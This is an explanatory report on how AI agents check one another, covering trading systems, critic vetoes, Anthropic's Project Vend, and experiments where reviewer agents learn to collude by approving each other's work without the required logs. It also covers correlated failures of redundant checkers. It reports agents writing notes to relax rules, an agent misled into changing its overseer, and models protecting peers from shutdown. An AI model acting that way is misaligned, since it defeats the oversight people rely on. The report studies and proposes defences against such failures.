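The pairing looks like a success in this game if only points matter. Both the averse and the risky agent earned more together than either did alone. But an agent lost only 10 points when the predator caught it and gained 36 at position 6, so it could be caught quite often and still come out ahead.

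The next table shows what the results would have been with a more dangerous predator, assuming that the agents made the same choices but lost 50 points each time it caught them.

| Who played | Points per round if capture costs 10 | Points per round if capture costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Averse, alone | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Risky, alone | 14.7 | −8.6 |
| Averse with risky | 15.9 | −0.8 |

The averse agent would now do better alone. The break-even point is a loss of about 40 points per capture. Real agents would presumably have played more carefully against such a predator, so the table is only a rough guide. But it shows why averaging is a poor rule when the cautious agent is there to prevent serious harm, since the average of a cautious choice and a very dangerous one can still be too dangerous.

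Okada and colleagues did not test a veto. The closest equivalent in this game would be to send the pair to the lower of the two positions, the furthest forward that both agents are willing to go. If the averse agents had kept to their solo choices under this rule, the predator would have caught the pair in about 15% of rounds. The pair would have earned about half as many points as it did under the averaging rule, although with a 50-point penalty for capture it would have scored higher than under averaging.

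The averse agents might not have made the same choices under a veto. Under the averaging rule, an agent that moves forward one position moves the pair only half a position, whereas under a veto it would control the outcome almost completely. That control might make it more careful, or it might never gather the evidence that led it to move forward in the actual experiment. With one of the personas that openly avoided risk, the pair would have stayed at position 1 and earned at most one point per round.

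### Arguments about risk in trading firms

Some trading systems use the reverse arrangement, in which the cautious agent can argue but has no say in the final decision. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, modelled on the departments of a trading firm. Analyst agents gather information about a company, then two researcher agents debate whether its share price will rise or fall, each arguing one side. A trader agent proposes what to do.

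The proposal then goes to a risk team of three agents, who argue from risk-seeking, neutral and conservative points of view. After a set number of rounds, a fund manager reads the discussion and decides how to adjust the trade. The conservative agent has no veto, so the trade goes ahead if the fund manager finds the risk-seeking agent more convincing.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on share prices from January to March 2024 and reported results for Apple, Google and Amazon. It returned between 23% and 27% on each, while buying and holding the shares would have lost 5% on Apple and gained 8% on Google and 17% on Amazon. The system's maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak to a later low, was between 0.9% and 2.1%. The researchers credit the risk team's debates with keeping it low.

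Their results don't isolate the effect of those debates, because they compare the complete system with buying and holding and with four mechanical trading rules, but not with a version that lacks the risk team. One of those rules, based on two measures of price momentum, had drawdowns of 1.1%, 1.6% and 1.1% on the same three shares without any debate, though it earned almost nothing.

The test period may also have made the system look better than it is. Its Sharpe ratio, which compares returns above a safe rate with how much they vary, was 8.2 on Apple. Xiao and colleagues consider anything above 3 excellent and say they had not expected such a high figure. They attribute it to the system having suffered few setbacks in those three months. This also means that the period did not really test the risk team.

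*TradingGroup* (Tian, Salim and Xue, 2025) replaced the debate about risk with a fixed rule. One of its five agents makes the final decision to buy, sell or hold, and a separate module sells automatically when a position's loss or profit reaches a limit. Each limit is the standard deviation of the share's daily returns over the past ten trading days, multiplied by a number that depends on the current trading style. For example, if the standard deviation is 2% and the multiplier is 3, the module sells after a loss of 6%.

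No agent can override this module's decision to sell, but one agent can change its limits by choosing an aggressive, balanced or conservative trading style, which determines the multipliers. The style also determines how much the system buys, because the conservative style invests only half of the available cash.

Unlike Xiao and colleagues, Tian and colleagues switched off their system's risk control to measure its effect. They tested the system on five shares over 127 trading days, from October 2022 to April 2023. On Netflix, switching off the risk control raised the return from 20.5% to 53.2% and the Sharpe ratio from 1.3 to 2.7. They report that switching it off made both returns and risk worse on the other four shares.

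Netflix's share price rose by 43% over this period, so a rule that sells after a certain profit would probably have sold too early. The Amazon results show why someone might still want the module. Buying and holding Amazon shares would have lost 13%, with a drawdown of 32%, while the complete system gained 40%, with a drawdown of 2%. Other parts of the system may also have contributed to that result.

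A user who cared equally about all five shares would probably keep the module. But five shares over six months are a small sample, and share prices tend to rise and fall together. The experiment suggests that a simple stop-loss rule can protect a trading system from its own bad decisions, but can greatly reduce returns when its decisions are good. Because the experiment didn't include a second agent, it doesn't show whether a cautious agent would do better than the rule.

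### A team of rivals

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a financial analysis system they built in which critic agents have a veto. They work for Isotopes AI, which runs the system. They argue that teams of agents should have common goals but opposing incentives. One agent prioritizes completeness, another practicality, and a third correctness. A result should go to the user only if it satisfies all three.

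The system has more than 50 agents, and a job passes through them as follows:

1. A planner works out the steps and writes down in advance what the result must achieve.
2. The user approves the plan.
3. Other agents write computer code for each step and run it.
4. Critics compare the results with the planner's criteria. A critic that rejects something sends it back to the agents that produced it, and they try again.
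5. If they keep failing, or if critics contradict one another, the system asks a person to decide.

The critics can veto the work of the agents that write the code, but those agents have no power over the critics. The critics and the writers use models from different companies, in the hope that they won't make the same mistakes. The agents also see summaries of the data instead of the data itself, so that a large spreadsheet doesn't give them more than they can process.

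Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report on 522 sessions with real users.

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Critics accepted the first attempt | 130 |
| The work passed after a critic of code or charts sent it back | 344 |
| The work passed after a critic of the finished output sent it back | 7 |
| The user rejected the result | 41 |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe this as a success rate of 92% and say that the critics reduced the error rate from 75% to 8%. The 75% is the share of sessions in which the critics rejected the first attempt, and it would be a true error rate only if every rejection was justified. They acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often critics rejected good work. This can be a serious problem. For example, the monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* vetoed almost as many correct answers as wrong ones.

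They suggest that unjustified objections do little harm because the agents eventually produce something the critic will accept. But if a writer keeps changing a correct calculation until a mistaken critic approves, the final version may be wrong. The 8% could also be misleading because it counts only the results that users rejected, so a wrong total that a user trusted would count as a success.

In the 392 sessions that needed extra attempts, those attempts accounted for 39% of what customers paid and 22% of the processing time. The difficult cases, the 28% of these sessions that needed at least six extra attempts, accounted for 68% of the money spent on retries.

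The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a single bookkeeping task that required matching nine invoices to a list of expenses and finding a $40 discrepancy. A leading model working alone succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and the full system in 18 of 20. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the system's favour about 8% of the time. The difference is probably real, but establishing its size would take more attempts at more tasks.

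Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also asked the single model to check its own work. In three of five attempts, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. They conclude that self-checking reduces accuracy, but they tested it only when the model had already answered correctly, so it could not have helped. Self-checking might still be worthwhile overall if it also corrects most wrong answers.

### Opposed aims or extra checking?

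The full system had advantages over the single model besides rivalry: written criteria, models from several companies, a different way of handling data and repeated chances to fix mistakes. It also took about four minutes per attempt, compared with one or two for the model alone. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

Some of the mistakes that the critics caught were ones that no agent in the system wanted. In one session with invoices, a critic noticed that the code had failed to extract invoice numbers from one supplier's documents, dates from another's and totals from a third's. The writers needed four attempts to fix the first problem and two for each of the others. Even a writer that cared only about finishing the job would have fixed a missing total after noticing it, because the job could not be finished properly without one.

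Critics sent back 392 sessions, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute 337 recoveries among them to the critic that checks code for faults such as syntax and logic errors. Whether code has such faults is a matter of fact, so agents with different aims should agree on it. Opposed aims would matter more if a writer wanted to use a quick approximation and a critic insisted on an exact figure, even though both understood the difference. The paper gives no count of such disagreements.

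An experiment that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite also supports extra checking as the explanation. Huang and colleagues put mistakes into some agents' work, then let the other agents challenge what they received and added an inspector to review messages. These measures recovered up to 96% of the errors the faulty agents made, and they seem to require only agents that look for mistakes.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to change only what each critic is told to care about, keeping the critics' models, criteria and number of attempts the same. If accuracy stayed at 90%, the opposing incentives would be unnecessary for this kind of work. They might still be useful in disputes about how much risk to take, but the 522 sessions contain little evidence on that.

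The paper also says that the critics' failures are close to independent, because each critic looks for a different kind of fault. As support, it multiplies the share of sessions that needed changes (75%), the share of those that got past the first critics (12%), and the share of those that also got past the last critic (85%). The product is almost exactly the 7.9% of results that users rejected. But the second and third rates are each measured only on the sessions left from the stage before, so the product would match whether or not the failures were independent.

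The last critic added little. The earlier critics dealt with 88% of the sessions that needed changes, and the last one dealt with only seven of the remaining 48. This may be because the last critic was looking for subtler problems, or because checkers tend to fail on the same cases.

### An AI chief executive

Giving an agent a stricter job doesn't guarantee that it will be strict. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop for the company's staff. It lost money in the first phase, partly because customers kept talking it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it a manager, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions would need its approval.

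Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour Cash turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently. But it approved about eight times as many, refunds tripled, and the number of store credits doubled.

The change could easily have increased the total amount the shop gave away, because a discount gives up part of the price and a refund gives up all of it. For example, if the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 20 refunds of $10, the total cost would have been $400. After the same percentage changes, it would give 20 discounts and 60 refunds, at a cost of $640. A manager who blocks one way of giving money away therefore has to monitor the others too. The shop was also growing, so some of the extra refunds may just reflect extra customers.

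The eight-to-one ratio of approvals to denials is hard to interpret. If most of the requests were reasonable, a good manager would have approved most of them. Claudius may also have stopped asking for discounts it expected the manager to refuse, in which case the manager prevented some losses without refusing a request. To find out, someone would have to review the requests and decide which ones deserved approval.

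Anthropic says that pressure from the manager, Seymour Cash, did not help much, and that the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of running the business, until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions.

The company's explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses. It suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the model to be helpful, which made the agents behave more like friends than like a business. Seymour Cash talked about discipline, but an agent's persona may not determine what it approves.

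The weakness was clearest when an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds, under which one side would later pay the other the difference between the fixed price and the market price. Neither agent saw a problem. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

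Making the manager, Seymour Cash, more cautious about money might not have helped here, because both agents needed to know about the law or think to look it up. Seymour Cash did the right thing once someone told it about the law.

Claudius could also lose track of who its manager was. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive, one of them persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a large group had voted for a name suggested by an employee called Mihir. Claudius then announced that Mihir was the chief executive, and the people running the project had to put Seymour Cash back in charge. An agent shouldn't be able to change who oversees it just because a customer has misled it. The usual way to prevent this is to store the manager's authority in software the agent can't edit.

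### What seemed to help the shop

Anthropic lists procedures among the changes that had the most effect. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, it had instructions to check both with its research tools before replying. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the prices and dates it quoted were more realistic. Claudius could also now see what the shop had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss.

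A required check has some of the same effect as a second agent, because it makes an agent look at evidence it would otherwise ignore. It can also be more reliable than a manager that overlooks the same problems. But it works only for problems that somebody has anticipated, and few shopkeepers would anticipate a problem with onion law.

The company also had more success with another new agent, Clothius, which designed and sold clothing and other branded goods, many at a good profit. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius and Claudius had clearly separate jobs, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. This supports dividing work between agents, but it is weak evidence about mutual oversight because neither agent's job was to check the other's decisions.

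None of this was a controlled experiment. As the second phase went on, Anthropic replaced the model behind Claudius with newer ones, gave it better tools, rewrote its instructions and opened shops in New York and London. Its staff also grew tired of trying to trick the agents, and it eventually invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to take over. The reporters found new ways to get things for free. Any of these changes could have affected profits or the number of discounts.

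Anthropic could have measured the manager's effect by sending a random half of Claudius's requests to Seymour Cash, letting Claudius decide the rest alone, and comparing the money given away in each half through discounts, refunds and credits. Sending a third group of requests to a manager built on another company's model would have helped show whether the shared model caused the problem.

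## Why do agents that check each other come to approve unchecked work?

An agent can stop checking another's work even when it has all the power it needs to check it. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, using a game in which two AI agents review each other's work over ten episodes.

In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and software logs every tool it uses. The agents then exchange messages, and each approves or rejects the other's work. The rules let an agent approve only if it has received its partner's complete log. But a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and the messages can carry only about 1,000. The complete log never arrives, so the rules require both agents to reject.

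After the verdicts, each agent gets 10 points if it judged its partner's work correctly and another 10 if its partner judged the agent's work correctly. Each agent then writes a private note that it can read in later episodes.

Unverified approval means accepting another agent's work without the evidence the rules require. In this game, an episode counts as collusion if both agents do it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened at some point in 93.6% of Shi and colleagues' runs, across ten models.

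The agents learn to do this over time. In one run that Luo and colleagues describe, an agent twice rejected its partner's work, as the rules required, and both times received feedback that the rejection was wrong because the work was correct. By the fourth episode, the agent had written itself a note that it "shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it approved the work. Its partner had learned to do the same.

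The agents were instructed to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, though one could defend them for breaking it, since nobody could comply and still approve anything. Breaking the rule let bad work through. Luo and colleagues ran the game with the model Qwen3.6-27B, and their figures imply that the agents approved 21 of 26 faulty pieces of work.

### Why blind approval pays

Suppose an agent has no log, and its partner's work is correct with probability *p*. Approving earns 10 points if the work is correct, or 10*p* on average. Rejecting earns 10 points if the work is faulty, or 10(1 − *p*) on average. Qwen3.6-27B solved about 87% of its tasks, so approving earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3.

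An agent's verdict on its partner's work has no effect on the points the agent gets from its partner's verdict. The agent therefore does better by approving whatever its partner does, and it needs nothing in return, unlike a supervisor who takes a bribe.

The obvious remedy is to punish agents for approving faulty work. To find out how large the penalty must be, Luo and colleagues score a correct verdict as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and subtract a further λ when an agent approves faulty work. Without the log, the expected scores are:

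- Approve: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)
- Reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*

Rejecting scores higher if λ(1 − *p*) is greater than 4*p* − 2, so the penalty must be greater than

λ = (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.87, this is 1.48/0.13, or about 11.4. The difference in value between a correct and a wrong verdict is 2 on this scale and 10 in the game, so the equivalent fine in the game is five times as large, about 57 points.

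| How often the partner is right | Penalty needed (λ) | Equivalent fine in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | 20 |
| 87% | 11.4 | 57 |
| 95% | 36 | 180 |
| 99% | 196 | 980 |

The penalty for approving faulty work must be larger when agents are better, because their partners have fewer chances to incur it. If an agent is right 99% of the time, one penalty has to outweigh what its partner gains by approving 99 correct pieces of work without checking them. A developer who set the right penalty for today's agents would have to raise it whenever the agents improved.

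A fine for the missing log doesn't have this problem, because it applies to every unverified approval, including approvals of correct work. With a fine of *F*, approving is worth 10*p* − *F*, so rejecting is better if *F* is greater than 20*p* − 10. This threshold is 7.4 points at *p* = 0.87 and never exceeds 10, however good the partner is. If the operator checks only one approval in ten, the fine has to be ten times as large, but 100 points is always enough.

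### How the agents talk themselves into it

The agents seem to learn from the feedback through their private notes. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents in Shi and colleagues' published runs wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first approved unchecked work. After such a note, agents that had been rejecting work switched to approving it 64% of the time, compared with 11% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%. The notes may partly record a change that was already under way, but they would still give an operator some warning.

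If the incentive explains the behaviour, models that solve more tasks should collude more. The evidence is mixed. On ten sequences of tasks, the five models that solved more than 88% of their tasks colluded in 68% to 83% of episodes. The other five ranged from 14%, for Gemma 4 31B, to 85%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A high success rate strengthens the incentive to approve work unchecked, but models differ in how readily they act on it.

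### What ends the habit

If the incentive is all that sustains the behaviour, removing it should end the behaviour. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with a version of the game that had only code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history, then resumed play from that point several times, changing one thing each time. Cahyono used 15 saved histories for each of three models.

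The next table shows how often both agents approved each other's work without the log in the episodes after the change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained fine of 10 points per unverified approval | 66% | 100% | 98% |
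| The same fine, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the habit, but the habit continued after the reward stopped. One DeepSeek agent noted that it should still follow the protocol and that the reward had stopped, and then approved the work.

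The agents' response to fines is harder to explain. A 10-point fine for the missing log makes rejection the better choice for each agent, yet it had little effect unless a message explained it. Even then, only GPT-6-Luna changed its behavior much.

Agents may approve unchecked work because, even with a fine on approvals, both score higher when both approve than when both reject. Suppose each agent is fined 10 points for each approval it gives and does correct work 87% of the time. If both approve, each expects 8.7 + 8.7 − 10 = 7.4 points. If both reject, each expects 2.6. If only one approves, it expects 0 and its partner expects 10. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, in which agents that meet repeatedly can do well by continuing to cooperate. Before the fine, each agent had a reason to approve whatever its partner did, but with the fine it gains from approving only if its partner approves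 in return.

But the agents may have been repeating what they had done before. When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent with a new copy that had no memory of the game, the newcomer never approved anything without the log. Among the remaining agents, GPT-6-Luna still approved the newcomer's work 73% of the time, DeepSeek 99% and Gemini 56%. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini did this less often than they had with their old partners, so reciprocity may have mattered a little.

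### New partners and partial memories

Replacing one agent worked less well while the reward continued. The new agent always rejected at first, but it learned from the feedback, and its partner was already approving. Cahyono counted collusion as having returned if both agents approved without the log at least twice in the next five episodes.

| Model of the remaining agent | Newcomer of the same model | Newcomer of a different model | Two newcomers of the same model |
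|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 18 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 29 of 30 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 22 of 30 | 4 of 15 |

Using a different model therefore didn't prevent collusion. How quickly collusion returned depended largely on the newcomer's model. It returned in 27 of 30 runs when a DeepSeek agent joined one of the other models, but in only 13 of 30 when GPT-6-Luna and Gemini were paired with each other.

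Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in all three models, but deleting only part of them did not work reliably. Deleting the past messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% of episodes for Gemini and left it at 100% for DeepSeek. Deleting the reasons the agents had given for their verdicts reduced collusion to 26% for GPT-6-Luna but hardly affected the others. Deleting the private notes made the least difference overall, as collusion continued in 66% of episodes for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for Gemini and 90% for DeepSeek. The notes may matter more for starting collusion than for sustaining it.

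An operator could also let agents remember only recent episodes. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono stopped the reward and limited the agents' memory to the last five episodes. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory and disappeared by the fourth episode. With full memory, agents still colluded in 72% of episodes after ten episodes without a reward.

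These results come from pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily. The type of task also matters. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, collusion fell to 1 episode in 25 once they were told that the reward had stopped.

### Letting the log through

The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work for three episodes. When checking that work, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek agents each approved it in 0 of 45 cases, and Gemini agents approved it in 2 of 45. Agents with wiped memories approved none of it.

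So the colluding agents could still check, and they were not determined to help their partners. In another small test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the log had arrived and told them that their partner would lose 10 points if it had not. None of them lied to protect the partner.

Outside a game, the full record may be too long to review, or it may belong to another company. Agents then have to rely on reports, which can mislead them. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents and introduced a fault at one of the first five steps. Each agent filed a report and could name the step it suspected. An AI auditor then had to find where the fault began.

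When no agent had named the right step, the auditor reading reports from agents running on GPT-4.1 mini found it only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given the raw documents from the same cases, the auditor was right 60% of the time. Deleting only the line that named a suspect from each report raised the auditor's accuracy from 4% to 45%.

But when an agent had named the right step, deleting the line reduced the auditor's accuracy from 71% to 56%. Designers who can't supply the raw evidence therefore need to know how often the reports are right before deciding whether to hide the reports' conclusions.

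### Training agents to wait for the evidence

A developer can also train agents to keep following the rule even though the game's feedback rewards breaking it. Luo and colleagues did this by scoring each verdict as follows:

| Evidence | Approve correct work | Approve faulty work | Reject correct work | Reject faulty work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log received | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

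When an agent doesn't have the log, rejecting the work is better by 1 point, however reliable its partner is. An agent can't get the highest score by rejecting everything, because it earns +1 only for judging work correctly when it has the log. A simple program checks whether the log has arrived by comparing it with the messages, so the training doesn't rely on another model's opinion.

The method credits each step leading to a verdict separately. A message gets the average score of the two verdicts it could influence, and a private note gets the score of the agent's next verdict. The method also rewards agents for solving their own tasks. In a shorter training run without this reward, their success rate was 81%, compared with 87% when it was included, and they colluded more.

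Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each and tested it on ten new games of ten episodes each. Collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, and the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. They still received feedback that their rejections were wrong, but they wrote fewer notes relaxing the rule and rarely acted on them.

The training also worked when only one agent in the pair received it. The trained agent approved work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its untrained partner did so in 69%. A company that controls only one of the two agents could therefore still use the training, although it would protect only the work that agent reviews.

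The results are weaker when agents can send the log. The share of verdicts that approved work without a complete log fell only from 47.5% to 33%. These figures include some agents that had received the whole log, but in a slightly different format that the program did not recognise. Under a more lenient check, the share fell from 35% to 21%.

Receiving the log doesn't guarantee a good review either. The paper's figures imply that, when the log could be sent, untrained agents approved 18 of 26 faulty pieces of work and trained agents approved 15 of 28. That difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement in stopping faulty work came from the games in which the log could not be sent, where the trained agents rejected almost everything.

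The training has also been tested on only one game and one basic rule, though it still worked when the wording of the rule and the length of messages changed. The method needs a rule that software can check, such as "approve this code only after the tests pass". It would be hard to apply to a rule that requires "adequate evidence of safety", because someone has to judge what is adequate.

### Borrowing from cartel law

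In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the methods people have long used against collusion into sanctions, rewards for informers, monitoring, changes to the market, and governance rules such as staff rotation. They suggest a version of each for AI agents. Researchers have tested some of these in experiments, though most of the experiments concern prices or access to resources rather than unverified approval.

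In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), two agents set prices for competing products. A warning in the prompt lowered their prices, but not always to the competitive level. Charging the agents for the expected damage to customers brought prices close to that level. Cahyono's fines had much less effect, perhaps because the agents had formed a habit before the fines began.

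**Informers.** Competition authorities often waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Breaking the Secret*, using simulated robots that could collude to take tasks from others or block their way. Each agent paid a deposit, and an agent that reported its partners received their deposits.

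With the models' randomness turned off, Gemini agents stopped colluding when the deposit reached 1,000, ten times the pay for a task, while DeepSeek agents stopped at 2,000. At a deposit of 500, removing the reward for reporting raised collusion among GPT agents from 53% to 67%.

This scheme depends on a manager who can tell true reports from false ones. In the verification game, the manager could, without an informer, check whether the log had arrived. Rewards for informers would be more useful when the agents know something that their operator can't easily check.

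Agencies rotate inspectors to keep them from getting too close to the firms they inspect. Cahyono's results suggest that rotation works poorly for agents that keep their memories, because each can take the habit of colluding to its next partner. Wiping their memories between jobs works better, but it also erases what they have learned about the work. If the reward for colluding remains, the wipes have to be frequent, since new pairs of DeepSeek agents all colluded again within four episodes.

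In Garra's experiment, adding another seller lowered prices more than either the warning or the damages. A new seller hurts a price cartel by taking its customers, but a third reviewer takes nothing from the other two. If it earned points in the same way, it would probably also learn to approve unchecked work.

The simplest option is to have software refuse any approval submitted without the complete log. Cahyono cites an experiment in simulated markets in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt but worked when it was enforced. In the verification game, this restriction would end unverified approval. It would also reject the 87% of work that was correct, so the operator would still need a way to deliver the logs.

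### Would different objectives help?

Both agents in the verification game earn points by the same formula, and each gains when its partner judges correctly. No published experiment seems to have given them opposed rewards. The payoffs still suggest what effect some differences between the agents would have.

A different risk attitude would not change an agent's choice in the original game. Approving gives the agent an 87% chance of 10 points, and rejecting gives a 13% chance of the same 10 points, so even an extremely cautious agent prefers to approve. Caution would matter only if approving faulty work carried a penalty.

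Changing the reward weighting would prevent blind approval only if the new weighting were extreme. An agent that counts approving faulty work as three times as bad as any other wrong verdict still does better by approving blindly if its partner is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the partner is right 87% of the time, the agent would reject only if it counted approving faulty work as more than about 12 times as bad.

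Directly opposed rewards would remove the shared gain. Suppose a developer pays the worker when its work passes and pays the reviewer 10 points for each faulty piece of work it rejects. The reviewer no longer benefits from approving work, but it can now reject everything without penalty. The developer could deduct points for rejecting correct work, but because 87% of the work is correct, any deduction above about 1.5 points would again make blind approval better than blind rejection. Opposed rewards could give the reviewer a reason to look for faults, but it would still need the log to find them.

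Developers cannot assume that agents with opposed rewards will act as rivals. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to.

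## How much protection is lost when two checkers fail on the same cases?

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of bad decisions, and a bad decision goes ahead only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 4% get through, as in Sah and Stiglitz's calculation. If the errors are correlated, the share that gets through is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of bad decisions that each checker misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With *p* at 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 lets 12% through. With a correlation of 1, the checkers miss exactly the same cases, so 20% get through and the second checker adds nothing.

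*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives a more general version of this formula, for components with different failure rates. The chance that both fail is the product of the two rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the failures tend to occur together.

Correlation does proportionally more damage when the checkers are good.

| Share each checker misses | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 1 |
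|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5.6% | 12% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.73% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% | 1% |

If two checkers each miss 1% of bad decisions and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, about 11 times as many bad decisions get past both as would if the misses were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second checker only halves the number of misses.

Engineers have long had to allow for machine components failing together. Littlewood cites a system of three components that works as long as at least two of them do, and that must fail less than once in 1,000 uses. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only about 0.5% of the time with a realistic allowance for shared causes.

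### Hard cases and easy cases

Two checkers' errors can be correlated even if the checkers never communicate and have nothing obvious in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this for programs that different people write separately to the same specification. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programs written by people who have never met tend to fail on the same ones.

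Suppose half of all bad decisions are easy to spot and neither checker ever misses them. Each checker misses 40% of the other half, independently of its partner. Each therefore misses 20% overall, as before. But both miss 16% of the hard half, so 8% of all bad decisions get through, twice as many as the overall miss rates suggest. (This corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.)

More generally, let *θ* be the chance that a checker misses a particular case. The share of cases that both miss is the average of *θ*², which equals *p*² plus the variance of *θ*. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee therefore conclude that separately written programs fail independently only under that condition, which they think is unlikely to hold in most applications.

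This makes a measured correlation easy to misread. An operator who tested the two checkers only on hard cases would find that each missed 40% and both missed the same 16%, which is a correlation of zero. But the pair would miss cases at twice the rate it did on the original mixture. The correlation between two checkers can change with the set of cases used to test them.

Adding more checkers helps as long as each has some chance of catching any given bad decision. In the example, a third checker reduces the share that gets through from 8% to 3.2%, and a fourth reduces it to 1.3%. If instead every checker misses the same tenth of bad decisions and has a one-in-nine chance of missing each of the others, each still misses 20% overall, but two checkers together let 11.1% through, and adding more can't reduce that share below 10%.

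Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which programs fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17. Voting can even do harm if there are inputs that most programs fail on, because adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs.

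### Checkers with opposite weaknesses

Two checkers can also fail together less often than independent checkers would, if the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written using deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing.

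Suppose method A produces checkers that miss 40% of one half of bad decisions and none of the other half, while method B does the reverse. Each checker misses 20% overall, but a pair with one checker from each method misses nothing. Their errors have a correlation of −0.25, so the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.

Most differences between methods will be less helpful. The next table adds a method C, whose checkers miss 30% of the cases in the half that is hard for A and 10% in the half that is easy for A.

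| Pair | Share of bad decisions that both miss |
|---|---|
| A with A | 8% |
| A with B | 0% |
| A with C | 6% |
| B with C | 2% |
| C with C | 5% |

A mixed pair never misses more than the average of the two matching pairs. For A and C, that average is 6.5%. But A with C still misses more than C with C. A designer who doesn't know where each method is weak can expect some benefit from mixing them, but might do better using the right method for both checkers.

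Improving the checkers can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs whose developers fix faults as they find them. Each program becomes more reliable, but together they may become less diverse. Training two AI reviewers on the same list of past mistakes could have a similar effect, leaving both weak on whatever the list omits.

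### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, engineers use several separately written programs for the same job. This used to be too expensive for most purposes, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply.

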